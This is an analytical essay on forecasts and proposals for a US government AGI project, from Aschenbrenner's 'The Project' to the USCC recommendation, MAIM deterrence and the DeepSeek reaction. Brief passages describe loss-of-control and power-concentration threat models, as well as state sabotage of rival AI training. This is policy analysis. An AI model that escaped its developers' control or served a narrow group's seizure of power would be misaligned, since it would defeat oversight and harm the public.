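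His argument starts with the speed of progress. The essay's summary, reproduced in BMann Consulting's *Article*, compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, four years later, to a smart high-school student. The computing power behind leading models was roughly tripling each year, and better algorithms were adding about as much again. If those trends continued, AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", and superintelligence would follow soon after.

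The forecast also rests on the military importance of superintelligence. Aschenbrenner expected it to make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, through new kinds of hacking, drones and biological weapons. He thought even a few months' lead might decide a war.

Leopold Aschenbrenner warned that AI companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, as quoted in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). He thought no private company could withstand a full Chinese espionage effort without extensive help from the intelligence agencies.

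Aschenbrenner predicted that something would then frighten officials in Washington, perhaps an AI that helped novices make biological weapons or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the laboratories. He compared this to the spring of 2020, when the United States went from ignoring Covid to shutting down within weeks, and Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP. He expected officials to be asking by 2026 or 2027 whether they needed an AGI Manhattan Project.

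Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* forecast that a government AI project, which he called "The Project", would be under way by late 2026, 2027 or 2028. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, a few hundred researchers move to a secure location, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the leading laboratories more or less voluntarily merge. The companies might work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, in a joint venture with the big cloud providers, so he did not think the state had to own anything. He also wanted the Project to be less secret from Congress than the Manhattan Project was, and suggested that the Senate confirm its key officials.

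Aschenbrenner described his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive". Yet he spends much of the chapter arguing that the country needs the Project because chief executives should not command the equivalent of a nuclear arsenal and because start-ups in a race will neglect safety. These reasons for wanting state control support the forecast only if officials come to share them, as he was sure they would.

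### Which premises carry the conclusion

The pace of AI progress mainly affects when the project is predicted to happen. If AGI took until 2035, the same reasoning would predict a project around then. In *AI Timelines and National Security* (August 2024), Kannegieter questioned the assumptions behind the 2027 date, but technical progress has since mostly supported Aschenbrenner's view. Dubach checked Aschenbrenner's predictions in May 2026 and reported in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true, gained support or were on track.

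Military importance matters more but isn't enough on its own, because governments buy fighter jets from private companies without taking over the whole aircraft industry. The forecast also depends on companies being unable to protect superintelligence even with government help, and on frightened officials then choosing to run its development instead of imposing conditions on it.

*Situational Awareness* treats security alone as almost enough reason to require the Project. But the danger of theft is about as good a reason for strict security rules at several competing companies as for merging them. A government project might not be secure either. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which argues for action and is not a neutral forecast, goes further than Aschenbrenner and claims that foreign powers have probably already penetrated the laboratories. But it also warns that a national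 project built with today's supply chains could end up with Chinese sabotage tools in its own data centres, and that bringing those supply chains home would take years.

Aschenbrenner's comparison with Covid shows that Washington can spend enormous sums once a threat is close, but it does not support his forecast of a government project. The government got its vaccines by funding drug companies and ordering doses in advance, and the companies stayed private. Timing is another weak point, as he acknowledged. If officials understood what was happening only once superintelligence was nearly finished, they might seize it, but they would hardly have built it.

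### Eleven people estimate the odds

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, tried to estimate how likely the forecast was to come true. Its report, *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, describes a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. The experts had worked at places such as the Pentagon, the CIA and a national laboratory.

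The organisers avoided the term AGI and asked about "AIR-10", an AI system that makes research on algorithms ten times faster. In principle, this could be tested by giving some research teams ten weeks without modern AI and others one week with the system, then having judges compare the results without knowing which was which. A project counted as government-led only if the government would decide when to start and stop developing the model and would acquire the finished model to use as it saw fit.

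Participants had to imagine that someone in the United States built the first AIR-10 by the end of 2035. On average they gave a 34% probability that a government-led project would be the one to do it. The policy experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%. They also estimated how likely each form of project was:

| Form of project | Probability | A reason for it | A reason against it |
|---|---|---|---|
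| Consortium of several laboratories | 14% | The government would not have to pick a winner | The companies are rivals |
| One private contractor | 9% | The company gets public money for work it already wants to do | Congress may be slow to fund it |
| Government laboratory throughout | 4% | The state could ban private AGI research and hire the staff | Government laboratories lag in talent and computing power |
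| Company nationalized partway through | 4% | A sudden disaster could demand quick action | Employees might resign in protest |
| Company compelled by law | 3% | It would be a fast response to a rival's breakthrough | Companies are already trying to build the system |

The group gave a 46% chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control a government project if there was one. Some participants thought national security would be the only reason for such a project. Others expected the Energy Department to take charge because of its supercomputers, or worried that military control would exclude the foreign researchers the leading laboratories rely on.

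Historical data suggested a higher figure than 34%. The organisers had classified 35 American innovations and found that the government had led 78% of megaprojects and 57% of technologies with both civilian and military uses, but only 23% of past AI breakthroughs. Weighting their five categories equally gave a 59% chance of a government-led AIR-10. Eight of the 11 participants raised their estimates after seeing these data, but only modestly. Four argued that the government would prefer to support private companies, and four argued that AIR-10 might arrive before a slow-moving government had organised a project.

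The 34% is an average of strongly differing views from a small group, and discussion did little to reconcile them. Participants' average 90% confidence interval ran from 11% to 61%. The other 66% includes much more than outcomes in which the government stays uninvolved. For example, it includes a government acquiring the system the day after a company finishes it. Three participants thought a government was more likely to acquire the system after it was built than to lead the work.

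In December 2024, the median answer to the Metaculus question *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* was May 2028, with a quarter of the probability falling after 2038. This does not contradict the workshop's forecast, because launching a project is easier than finishing first. In January 2025, the prediction market *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?* stood at 35%. It would resolve yes only if several details Aschenbrenner had predicted all came true, including the move of the core researchers to a secure site.

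### Soft nationalization

In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke (2024) agreed with Aschenbrenner that national security would lead the US government to get involved, but they thought a single Project was unlikely. They expected the government to gradually tighten its control of several private companies and to take full ownership only as a last resort.

They sorted the possible steps into 13 groups, each ranging from mild to severe. On personnel, the government might begin by requiring security clearances and end by employing the researchers itself. It might first ask companies to report their computing power, and could eventually own the data centres itself. Many of the steps have precedents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power stations, for example, and the government took a majority stake in General Motors in 2009.

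In one of their scenarios, set in 2029, American intelligence learns that China is developing swarms of AI-controlled drones. The US government responds by expanding military partnerships with AI companies, requiring clearances, restricting research exports and putting government representatives on company boards. The companies remain private, but the government has considerable influence over what they do.

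Cheng and Katzke presented this as an alternative to Aschenbrenner's forecast, which they took to mean that the government would nationalize all frontier research. Their reading overstates the disagreement, because Aschenbrenner also expected something like defence contracting. The two forecasts differ mainly over whether the companies would merge.

Readers of *Soft Nationalization* raised two good objections. One, made in the comments, was that its legal and economic obstacles assume a government that regards AI as a fairly normal technology, whereas officials who feared superintelligence would find a way round them. The authors replied that owning AI is different from controlling it, and that a government could get the control it wanted over military uses without ownership. The other objection was that "soft nationalization" covers too much, and that the forecast can hardly fail if every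 new rule counts. Many industries face inspections and hold government contracts, and nobody says the state has nationalized them.

### The government in *AI 2027*

Another former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* with four co-authors in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month. In the scenario, China moves first, beginning to nationalize its AI research in mid-2026, though public evidence from the real 2026 does not show this. Late that year, the Pentagon quietly gives OpenBrain contracts for cyber operations, data analysis and research.

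In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, a White House memo in February 2027 sets out options up to full nationalization of the AI company OpenBrain. The president's advisers from the technology industry warn against ruining a valuable company, so he only adds security requirements to its government contract. China then steals OpenBrain's best model, and the White House responds by putting military and intelligence staff on the company's security team. By May everyone working on OpenBrain's models needs a security clearance, and by August the government is wiretapping employees. The government also has a contingency plan to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents direct industry, to seize rival companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain. That would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%.

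For most of *AI 2027*, the state protects and increasingly directs one private company. The story has two endings. In the one where developers slow down, the government goes further, combining the leading American projects and bringing in outside researchers and overseers. The plan works technically, but the resulting superintelligence obeys a small group of company leaders and officials, which gives them power over humanity's future. *AI 2027* does not present even this better outcome as good government.

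Kokotajlo told Lawfare in 2026 that *AI 2027* had been a best guess, while the team's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, was a recommendation that assumed the government would follow it. The team considered the earlier scenario's account of 2027 much less well grounded than its account of 2025 and 2026, and thought progress might be up to five times slower or faster.

Such forecasts can influence the people whose behaviour they predict. In an interview quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, Vice President JD Vance said he had read *AI 2027*. The IAPS workshop report warned that overconfident claims about an American project could be self-fulfilling, for instance by prompting other countries to start their own.

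### Why the state might stay a customer

Soon after Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepted his premises about progress and military importance but rejected his conclusion. It compared AI to electricity, which is also powerful and essential to every army. Private companies developed electricity and still supply most of it, while the government protects specific military products, such as the design of a bomber. If AI is a general input that armed forces combine with their own secret data and tools, they can buy it as they buy electricity and guard only the final product.

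This is the most persuasive objection to the forecast, but it overlooks theft. Unlike a power station, model weights can be copied, and a thief who copies them gets most of what the developer paid for. One reader made a similar point in reply, arguing that the training run is the difficult step, so the government would want to protect the weights. The strength of the comparison with electricity probably depends on how much a rival could immediately do with a stolen model.

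A government that wanted to run frontier AI would have trouble staffing it. Even expedited federal hiring routinely takes three to six months, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), and pay is far below the private sector's. Many posts in a crisis would also need clearances that only American citizens can get. Hiring companies as contractors would avoid most of these problems, though not the need for clearances, which helps explain why the workshop rated a consortium or a single contractor well above a government laboratory. The companies also hold most of the chips, though a state could seize those more easily than it could make unwilling researchers do good work.

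The law makes some kinds of control much easier than others. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* notes that a president can tighten export controls or use emergency economic powers without a vote in Congress, but cannot nationalize a company that way. Those powers could stop a company from moving its money or model weights abroad. Milder measures have also met legal objections. President Biden's executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their models, and the Mercatus Center argued that this stretched a law meant for producing and stockpiling physical goods. A serious emergency might overcome such objections, but without one they make gradual control more likely than a sudden takeover.

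### How to score the forecast

Aschenbrenner's broadest claim, that superintelligence will "in some way" belong mainly to national security, would fit almost any future in which the Pentagon takes a strong interest in AI. Four narrower markers make it possible to tell the forecasts apart:

| Marker | What would count | Who expects it |
|---|---|---|
| A single programme | The leading developers combine their frontier work under government coordination | Situational Awareness, and one ending of *AI 2027* |
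| State ownership | The government takes a controlling stake in a frontier developer, or moves its work into a government laboratory | Nobody, as the likeliest outcome |
| Imposed security | Officials require vetting, clearances or secure sites for frontier work | Situational Awareness, Cheng and Katzke and *AI 2027* |
| State direction of research | Officials decide when the training of frontier models starts and stops | Situational Awareness; *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* gives 34% to this combined with acquisition of the model |

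Imposed security is the weakest test, because all three forecasts that address it predict it. The existence of a single programme is the best test of whether Aschenbrenner or the advocates of soft nationalization were right. State direction is the hardest to observe, because the relevant terms might be in a classified contract. It is also easy to confuse with a veto. Under the workshop's definition, a president who could halt a dangerous training run but had no right to the finished model would not be leading a project.

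Ownership can be a misleading measure of government control. A government might buy a small stake in an AI company for the dividends and leave its research alone, or control a company closely without owning any shares. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, written after the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic in early 2026, warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies.

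Dubach recorded that by 21 May 2026 the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the government had not invoked the Defense Production Act for an AGI project. Export controls had loosened, the opposite of what Aschenbrenner wanted. His forecast for the Project runs to 2028, so it is too early to call it wrong, but its political predictions were lagging well behind its technical ones.

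## The slogan in the 2024 election year and the replies to it

A commission that advises Congress recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in November 2024, more than a year before Aschenbrenner had expected officials to be discussing one. Allies of Donald Trump had already used the phrase in a draft executive order that summer, during the presidential campaign.

### "Manhattan Projects" in the plural

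The draft became public in July, when Trump was the Republican candidate. The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024) described a copy the newspaper had seen. The order would launch a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology and start an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations". It would also create "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models and protect systems from foreign adversaries. One section was titled "Make America First in AI".

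An anonymous source said that employees of the America First Policy Institute, a nonprofit led by former Trump officials, had been involved with the draft. The institute replied that the draft did not represent its official position and was one of the thousands of policy ideas it received every month. Trump's campaign sent the newspaper a link to an old blog post, which said that no policy was official unless it came from Trump or an authorised member of his team.

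The plural matters because only a single project can have first call on money, engineers and materials, as the original did. Several projects would have to compete for them, as ordinary weapons programmes do. A series also has no common goal, so nobody can say whether it has succeeded. It does leave room for more contractors. The Post wrote that more military spending on AI would probably benefit Anduril, Palantir and Scale, technology companies that already worked for the Pentagon and whose executives had backed Trump.

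The draft also combined the slogan with deregulation. A year earlier, Samuel Hammond had wanted a Manhattan Project that would put the leading AI companies under government supervision, whereas Trump's allies offered companies military work and proposed that industry should lead the bodies that checked its models. They used the phrase to refer to security, and nothing in the Post's account suggests that any of the projects was meant to build AGI.

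Trump revoked President Biden's AI order when he returned to office in January 2025, as the Republican platform had promised. The AI order Trump signed three days later did not include any Manhattan Projects.

### The commission's recommendation

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to report each year on the security implications of trade with China. Two weeks after the 2024 election, its members asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The proposal is the first of ten key recommendations in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which makes 32 recommendations in all. Most of the others concern trade, investment and export controls, such as ending the tariff exemption for parcels worth less than $800.

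All 12 commissioners voted for the report, which made the recommendation bipartisan. But they were approving the whole volume, so the vote does not show how many of them cared about AGI.

They suggested that Congress give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also suggested that the defence secretary give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority in the federal system for allocating industrial supplies. A company that receives a DX-rated order has to fill it before its other orders. General Groves had obtained similar authority for the bomb project in 1942. It is less clear whose orders the rating would delay in AI, because the biggest buyers of advanced chips were among the companies the programme would hire.

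The commissioners did not name a sum, a deadline or an agency to run the programme. Their definition of AGI was also hard to use as a target. It described systems "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain, which would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", so a system that only equalled people would meet the first requirement and fail the second.

### How much the report supports it

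Commissioner Michael Kuiken, a former national security adviser to Senator Chuck Schumer, told Axios (2025) that he had put the idea to his colleagues. Its most prominent promoter was another commissioner, Jacob Helberg. He was a senior adviser to Alex Karp, who was calling for a Manhattan Project for battlefield AI in 2024. The report's technology chapter draws on a February 2024 hearing, USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), part of which Helberg chaired.

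"China is racing towards AGI," Helberg told Reuters on the day of publication (Tong, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*). He argued that the first countries to exploit a period of rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. His example of a public-private partnership was far more modest than a Manhattan Project. He said the government could make it easier to get permits for data centres, because a shortage of energy infrastructure was holding back the training of large models.

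The report does not support Helberg's claim about China. It refers to AGI only in recommending the programme. According to the chapter behind the recommendation, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the United States led in AI models, total computing power and, with its allies, advanced chips. China was making rapid progress but "having mixed success" across the main areas of AI. The chapter calls the two countries "neck-and-neck" in emerging technologies as a whole, which include batteries and electric cars, where China was ahead. It mentions China's atomic bomb programme but identifies no equivalent for AGI.

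The chapter also attributes some of China's inefficiency to its state-directed system, a criticism that could apply to the state programme the commission wants. The commissioners could answer that they proposed contracts with private companies, not a government takeover of research.

Their case does not strictly depend on China having an AGI programme. If whoever gets AGI first gains a lasting advantage, the United States has a reason to hurry even if China is doing something else. But then "racing" is misleading, and they also have to explain why the first country would keep its lead, given that the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years.

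### Kuiken's defence

In February 2025, Kuiken gave Axios a better argument than Helberg's. He had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies for a warning. This reasoning has some force, since the secret lithography laboratory in Shenzhen later showed that China could hide a large technical project for years. But no evidence could count against it, because even if intelligence officers found no Chinese programme, the United States would have to race in case they had missed one. The "missile gap" of 1960 had grown out of similar uncertainty.

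He also said the government would work with companies through contracts, and he described the Manhattan Project and Apollo as "contracts with industry" to reach an objective. Contractors did do much of the work on both, but his description leaves out that Groves controlled what they could know and that the government owned the bomb.

When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one. His reply did not address whether either government could control it. He acknowledged risks and said the country would have to confront them. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, was not worried about the Trump administration's light regulation. He was more afraid of complacency while China surged ahead.

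### From a recommendation to a catchphrase

Congress did not set up the programme. In early 2025 it was busy with a budget bill, and the commissioners were still presenting their report to lawmakers and officials. In November 2025 the administration launched the Genesis Mission by executive order, calling it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Executive Order Launches AI ‘Genesis Mission’*).

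The recommendation nonetheless gave the slogan an official source, and some of those who repeated it made it grander or changed its meaning. The German technology site The Decoder ran the headline *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, although the article correctly named a commission. *America's Superintelligence Project* cites the recommendation as the high point of growing calls for the government to help secure frontier research. The commissioners had asked for a race to build AGI, and neither of the two measures they suggested concerned protecting it from spies.

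The commission moved on to other concerns. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a staff paper published in March, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but is about how China's open models and factory data reinforce each other. It warns that restricting the chips China needs for training may not stop the country from building an advantage in its physical economy. In August, Kuiken, by then vice chair, called a national data strategy "our most important recommendation", according to the Chinese news site Guancha (2026), relaying a Reuters report. The commission's next annual report, published on 18 November, contained 30 recommendations, and Radio Free Asia (2026) named AI, chips and data security as its main themes.

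### Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang on sabotage

Eric Schmidt had been warning Washington about Chinese AI since 2017. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* lists him among the people who appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about a race with China. In March 2025 Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang published the best-known argument against running that race as a Manhattan Project. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Wang headed Scale AI, one of the companies the Post had expected to gain from the draft order.

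Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, treat the commission's proposal as an example of a "monopoly strategy", in which one country tries to build superintelligence first and then dictate terms to the rest. They imagine a compound in the American desert, visible to satellites, full of chips and staffed by top researchers, many of whom would have to be Chinese nationals. The project would threaten China's survival whether or not the Americans kept control of the superintelligence. If they kept control, they could use it against China, and if they lost control, it might endanger everyone. China would therefore have a reason to stop the project before anyone knew which would happen.

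A state that wanted to stop a rival's AI project could begin with espionage, then use hackers or blackmailed insiders to degrade the model during training. If that failed, it could openly attack the power stations or cooling systems that served the data centre, and as a last resort it could bomb the site. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. The paper presents MAIM as a description of a situation that rivals may soon be in, not as a recommendation to attack.

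Hendrycks explained the reasoning that month in a podcast episode, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). Once an AI could do research as well as a leading scientist, a company with about 200 researchers could run 100,000 copies of it, each working perhaps 100 times as fast as a person. This might suddenly advance military technology. A country that could track submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a reliable missile shield, might no longer fear nuclear retaliation, so its rivals would try to prevent that while they still could.

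He also thought the plan's practical assumptions were out of date. Nobody could hide a trillion-dollar data centre or the disappearance of several hundred top researchers, and the American lead over China had shrunk, so the United States could no longer count on a comfortable win. Later that month he made the argument in The Economist, in an article that his organisation, CAIS, listed as *Dan warns against a Manhattan Project for AI* (2025).

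The three authors want the United States to keep competing. They want it to make more of its own chips, build drones, attract talent and keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists. On Chinese state spying, Hendrycks took nearly the opposite position to Aschenbrenner. He did not want companies to try to shut the spies out completely, because he thought this would take years and companies would lose much of their workforce. He also thought some mutual visibility would calm both sides, as the Open Skies Treaty had done by letting countries fly over one another's territory.

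### How strong the sabotage argument is

The case against racing is hardest to reject for people who accept the strongest case for it, a problem that AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* calls the "Manhattan Trap". If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, China would be rational to treat an American project as a threat to its existence. The article adds that a race makes developers more likely to lose control of the system, and that the winner's government could use it to undermine the liberal democracy it was supposed to defend.

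The argument is weaker as a forecast. It requires Chinese leaders to believe in superintelligence, recognise in time that a project is close to achieving it, and prefer the risk of war with a nuclear power to an American lead. Before 1949, the United States had strong reasons to stop the Soviet bomb but did not attack, partly because it expected to have more time. Hendrycks acknowledged that China was not yet discussing any such policy. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, which also opposes an "AI Manhattan Project", concedes that a strategic monopoly would probably require overcoming nuclear deterrence, "a high bar". Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* divides the theory into three main claims and reviews a literature in which each has critics.

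Much of what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang attack is also missing from the commission's text. The commission proposed contracts and priority supplies but did not mention a desert site or a single team. Those details came from Los Alamos and from forecasts like Aschenbrenner's, and the commission invited readers to assume them by choosing the Manhattan Project as its model. But the commission itself used the word "racing", and a rival could find an openly declared race alarming wherever the computers were.

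The three authors accept that the same fear should apply to private companies trying to build superintelligence. A Chinese general would hardly care whether OpenAI or the Pentagon owned the data centre. The best reason to consider a government project more provocative is that it makes national dominance an official aim.

### Chessen and Martell's case for Apollo

In April 2025 Matt Chessen, a former American diplomat at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, replied to the commission in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025). They agreed that American leadership in AGI was vital and that the country might need a programme costing around $100 billion a year, but they wanted it modelled on Apollo.

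Their main argument was that people adopt a technology when they understand its risks and think the benefits are larger, and that secret military development of AI would give people good reason to distrust it. They cited nuclear power as a warning. By their count, it had caused 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, but its association with the bomb and the public's fear of radiation had badly slowed its adoption.

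They also thought the Manhattan Project was a poor guide to winning. The bomb had a single use, while AGI would be a general-purpose technology, and the country that applied it most widely would gain most. A contest to build the largest data centres and power supplies might favour China, which planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was adding generating capacity five times as fast as the United States.

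Chessen and Martell's programme had seven parts:

- spreading AI through the economy, with education and local advice for small businesses like that which agricultural extension offices give farmers
- civilian uses with measurable results, such as personalised teaching and better health care
- research into alternatives to the transformer, the design behind current language models
- research on safety and security, including protection of models from theft
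- a national store of data, including records of how experts solve real problems
- much more electricity, especially from nuclear fission
- diplomacy with China to prevent a militarised race

This is a sensible list, but it is not much like Apollo. Kennedy set one goal with a deadline, and NASA did not have to teach small businesses to use its technology. The 2009 energy bill that borrowed the Manhattan Project's name also had seven goals. The agricultural extension offices are a closer model for most of what Chessen and Martell want, though politicians are unlikely to invoke them when announcing an AGI programme.

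They also hope that an AI moonshot would unite the nation, though Apollo divided Americans in the 1960s. Apollo was, however, an American programme that competed openly with the Soviets without threatening their survival. That precedent supports the diplomatic part of the plan if China believes that the programme is peaceful. A government that spent $100 billion a year on AGI and defence applications might find it hard to prove its peaceful intent.

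The authors admitted that a large federal programme might seem unrealistic while the Trump administration was cutting the government. They argued that the administration could not achieve the global AI dominance it wanted without one.

Others thought Washington had drawn the wrong lessons from the bomb. In September 2025, The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* argued that the real lessons were to attract talent and fund research steadily, and that China was applying them. On this view, people who make the comparison remember the final rush to build the bomb but overlook the talent and research that made it possible.

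### Secrecy, rivalry and companies

All three positions assume that advanced AI will strongly influence national power, that China is the main competitor and that the American government should do more. None proposes nationalizing the companies or halting their work.

| | USCC and Kuiken | *Superintelligence Strategy* | Chessen and Martell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Not addressed in the recommendation | Impossible for a large project, and some openness between rivals is stabilising | Harmful, because the public would not trust the result |
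| Rivalry with China | Get AGI first | Compete in chips, drones and robots, but deter any bid for superintelligence | Get ahead by spreading AI through society, and avoid a military race |
| Companies | Contractors, with public money and first call on supplies | Private developers that test their models for catastrophic misuse | Partners in a programme that also includes schools, states and civil society |

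The commission and its critics disagree more deeply about rivalry than about the name. Kuiken put the Manhattan Project and Apollo in the same category, and he could have called his programme an Apollo project without changing either of its two measures. The new name might have reassured some of the public, as Chessen and Martell hoped, but it would not have answered Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who object to one country trying to get superintelligence before everyone else.

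## DeepSeek as a "Sputnik moment", 2025

Two months after the commission called for a race to AGI, a Chinese company gave Washington the kind of shock that earlier advocates had lacked. On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). Anyone could download R1 and build on it, though DeepSeek did not release the training data.

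The reaction took almost a week to build. DeepSeek's free app topped the App Store charts, and on Sunday 26 January Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, posted that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment". (Writers had already used the phrase for AlphaGo's effect on China and, as South China Morning Post's *Here’s why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* noted, for the effect of China's AI plan on Washington.) Before trading began on Monday, Hetzner (2025) reported in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’* that the chip designer Nvidia looked likely to lose about $350 billion in value. It lost about $600 billion, or 17%. Siegler (2026) wrote in *DeepSought* that this was still the record a year later.

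Investors worried that Nvidia would sell fewer chips if good models needed fewer, whereas Sputnik had frightened Americans in 1957 by raising the prospect of Soviet missiles. Andreessen's phrase linked the worry about chip sales to a much older one about national standing.

### What the $5.6 million covered

Much of the shock came from R1's low reported cost. Commentators often gave a figure of $5.6 million, but that was for training V3, a general-purpose model that DeepSeek had released in December and then used as the basis for R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates the cost as $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a weaker version of Nvidia's leading chip made for the Chinese market.

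The company said openly that this figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research and trial experiments. It also excludes the further training that turned V3 into R1. Because DeepSeek calculated the total by multiplying chip hours by a rental rate, it does not show the cost of buying a cluster of 2,048 chips or paying the people who ran it.

The figure does support a narrower claim, that V3 was remarkably cheap to train for its quality. One estimate put the cost at a fiftieth of what comparable models cost. But it makes no sense to compare the $5.6 million with the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners announced for their Stargate data centres the day after R1 came out. The $5.6 million is the rent for a single training run, while Stargate is a plan for years of construction.

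Some people did not believe the cost figure. The entrepreneur Neal Khosla called DeepSeek a Communist Party "psyop" that was faking low costs to make American AI unprofitable. Alex Rampell, a partner at Andreessen's firm, found such allegations unconvincing given China's strength in mathematics, though he agreed that DeepSeek's spending was hard to confirm.

### Was it another Sputnik?

Rampell (2025), in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, argued that the Sputnik comparison "probably understates" the event, because a rocket takes a year to replace while software can reach billions of people at once. He also expected whoever controlled AI to control its answers to political questions, such as what happened in Beijing on 4 June 1989.

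In *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, the columnist Fareed Zakaria agreed that this was "in some ways a much bigger deal than Sputnik". Few people in 1957 thought the Soviet economy as a whole was more advanced than America's. Now, despite years of American chip bans, a private Chinese company had excelled cheaply in what Zakaria called the most important technology for the future. He added that outsiders did not know exactly what the model had cost, how far DeepSeek had relied on American models, or whether the Chinese government had quietly helped.

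These are good reasons to think R1 mattered, but they do not make it much like Sputnik. The Soviets had done something no American had managed, while DeepSeek had roughly matched a product that OpenAI was already selling. Yasir Atalan made one of the more careful rejections of the comparison in *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Atalan pointed out that the Soviets had built Sputnik largely without American help, whereas DeepSeek used American chips and drew on research that both countries shared. AI also advances through many small steps that rivals copy from one another, so no single launch decides much.

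Atalan nonetheless ended by calling R1 "not a Sputnik moment, yet", and warned that the next Chinese breakthrough could be one. He also suspected that the Chinese government had coordinated R1's release with releases from three other laboratories before the Lunar New Year, but offered no evidence.

The British writer Kenan Malik (2025) argued in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment* that the comparison revealed "less about DeepSeek than about American neuroses". He saw no technical advance in R1; only the price was new. In a test by NewsGuard, which rates news sites, DeepSeek's chatbot made false claims 30% of the time, against 40% for ten leading chatbots, and gave no answer 53% of the time, against 22%. Malik thought that if an American university had built the model, people would have praised it without the global tumult.

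He may be right, but V3 was also Chinese, and DeepSeek published its cost in December, a month before the crash. Chinese origin alone was evidently not enough to cause a panic. The reasoning model, the popular app and the change of president in Washington probably all contributed.

Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist at Princeton, had a different objection, quoted at length in *How to Respond to the Chinese AI Challenge* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025). A Sputnik moment implies that a country can regain its lead. Tufekci thought the United States could not, because the expertise, data and technology behind advanced AI had already spread around the world. She wanted the country to prepare for AI's effects instead.

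Several people who interpreted R1 also had something to gain. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, many of which build products on other companies' models and benefit when those models are cheap and lightly regulated. In 2024 it had paid for a website warning that a Californian safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI", as Transformer reported. The firm therefore already favoured light regulation before R1 appeared. In August 2025 it joined Greg Brockman of OpenAI in launching a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry.

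Critics also saw DeepSeek as confirming their existing views. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, blamed the American companies' embarrassment on their habit of buying rivals. She compared them to Boeing, which the government had protected as a "national champion" and allowed to absorb its last American competitor in 1997. Siegler observed that Khan, Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella were all fitting DeepSeek into their own narratives.

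### The demands of 1958 and 2025

Within a year, Sputnik led to two new public agencies and a law that paid for thousands of graduate fellowships. Rampell recalled that history approvingly, including the government's "expensive crash program", but called for open innovation and low regulatory burdens. He shared the alarm of 1957 but wanted the government to do less in most respects.

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, similarly said R1 showed that the president had been right to rescind Biden's AI order, which he said had "hamstrung" American companies. R1 gave the administration a new argument for a policy it already had. Trump had rescinded Biden's order on the day R1 came out and signed his own three days later, both before Andreessen's post.

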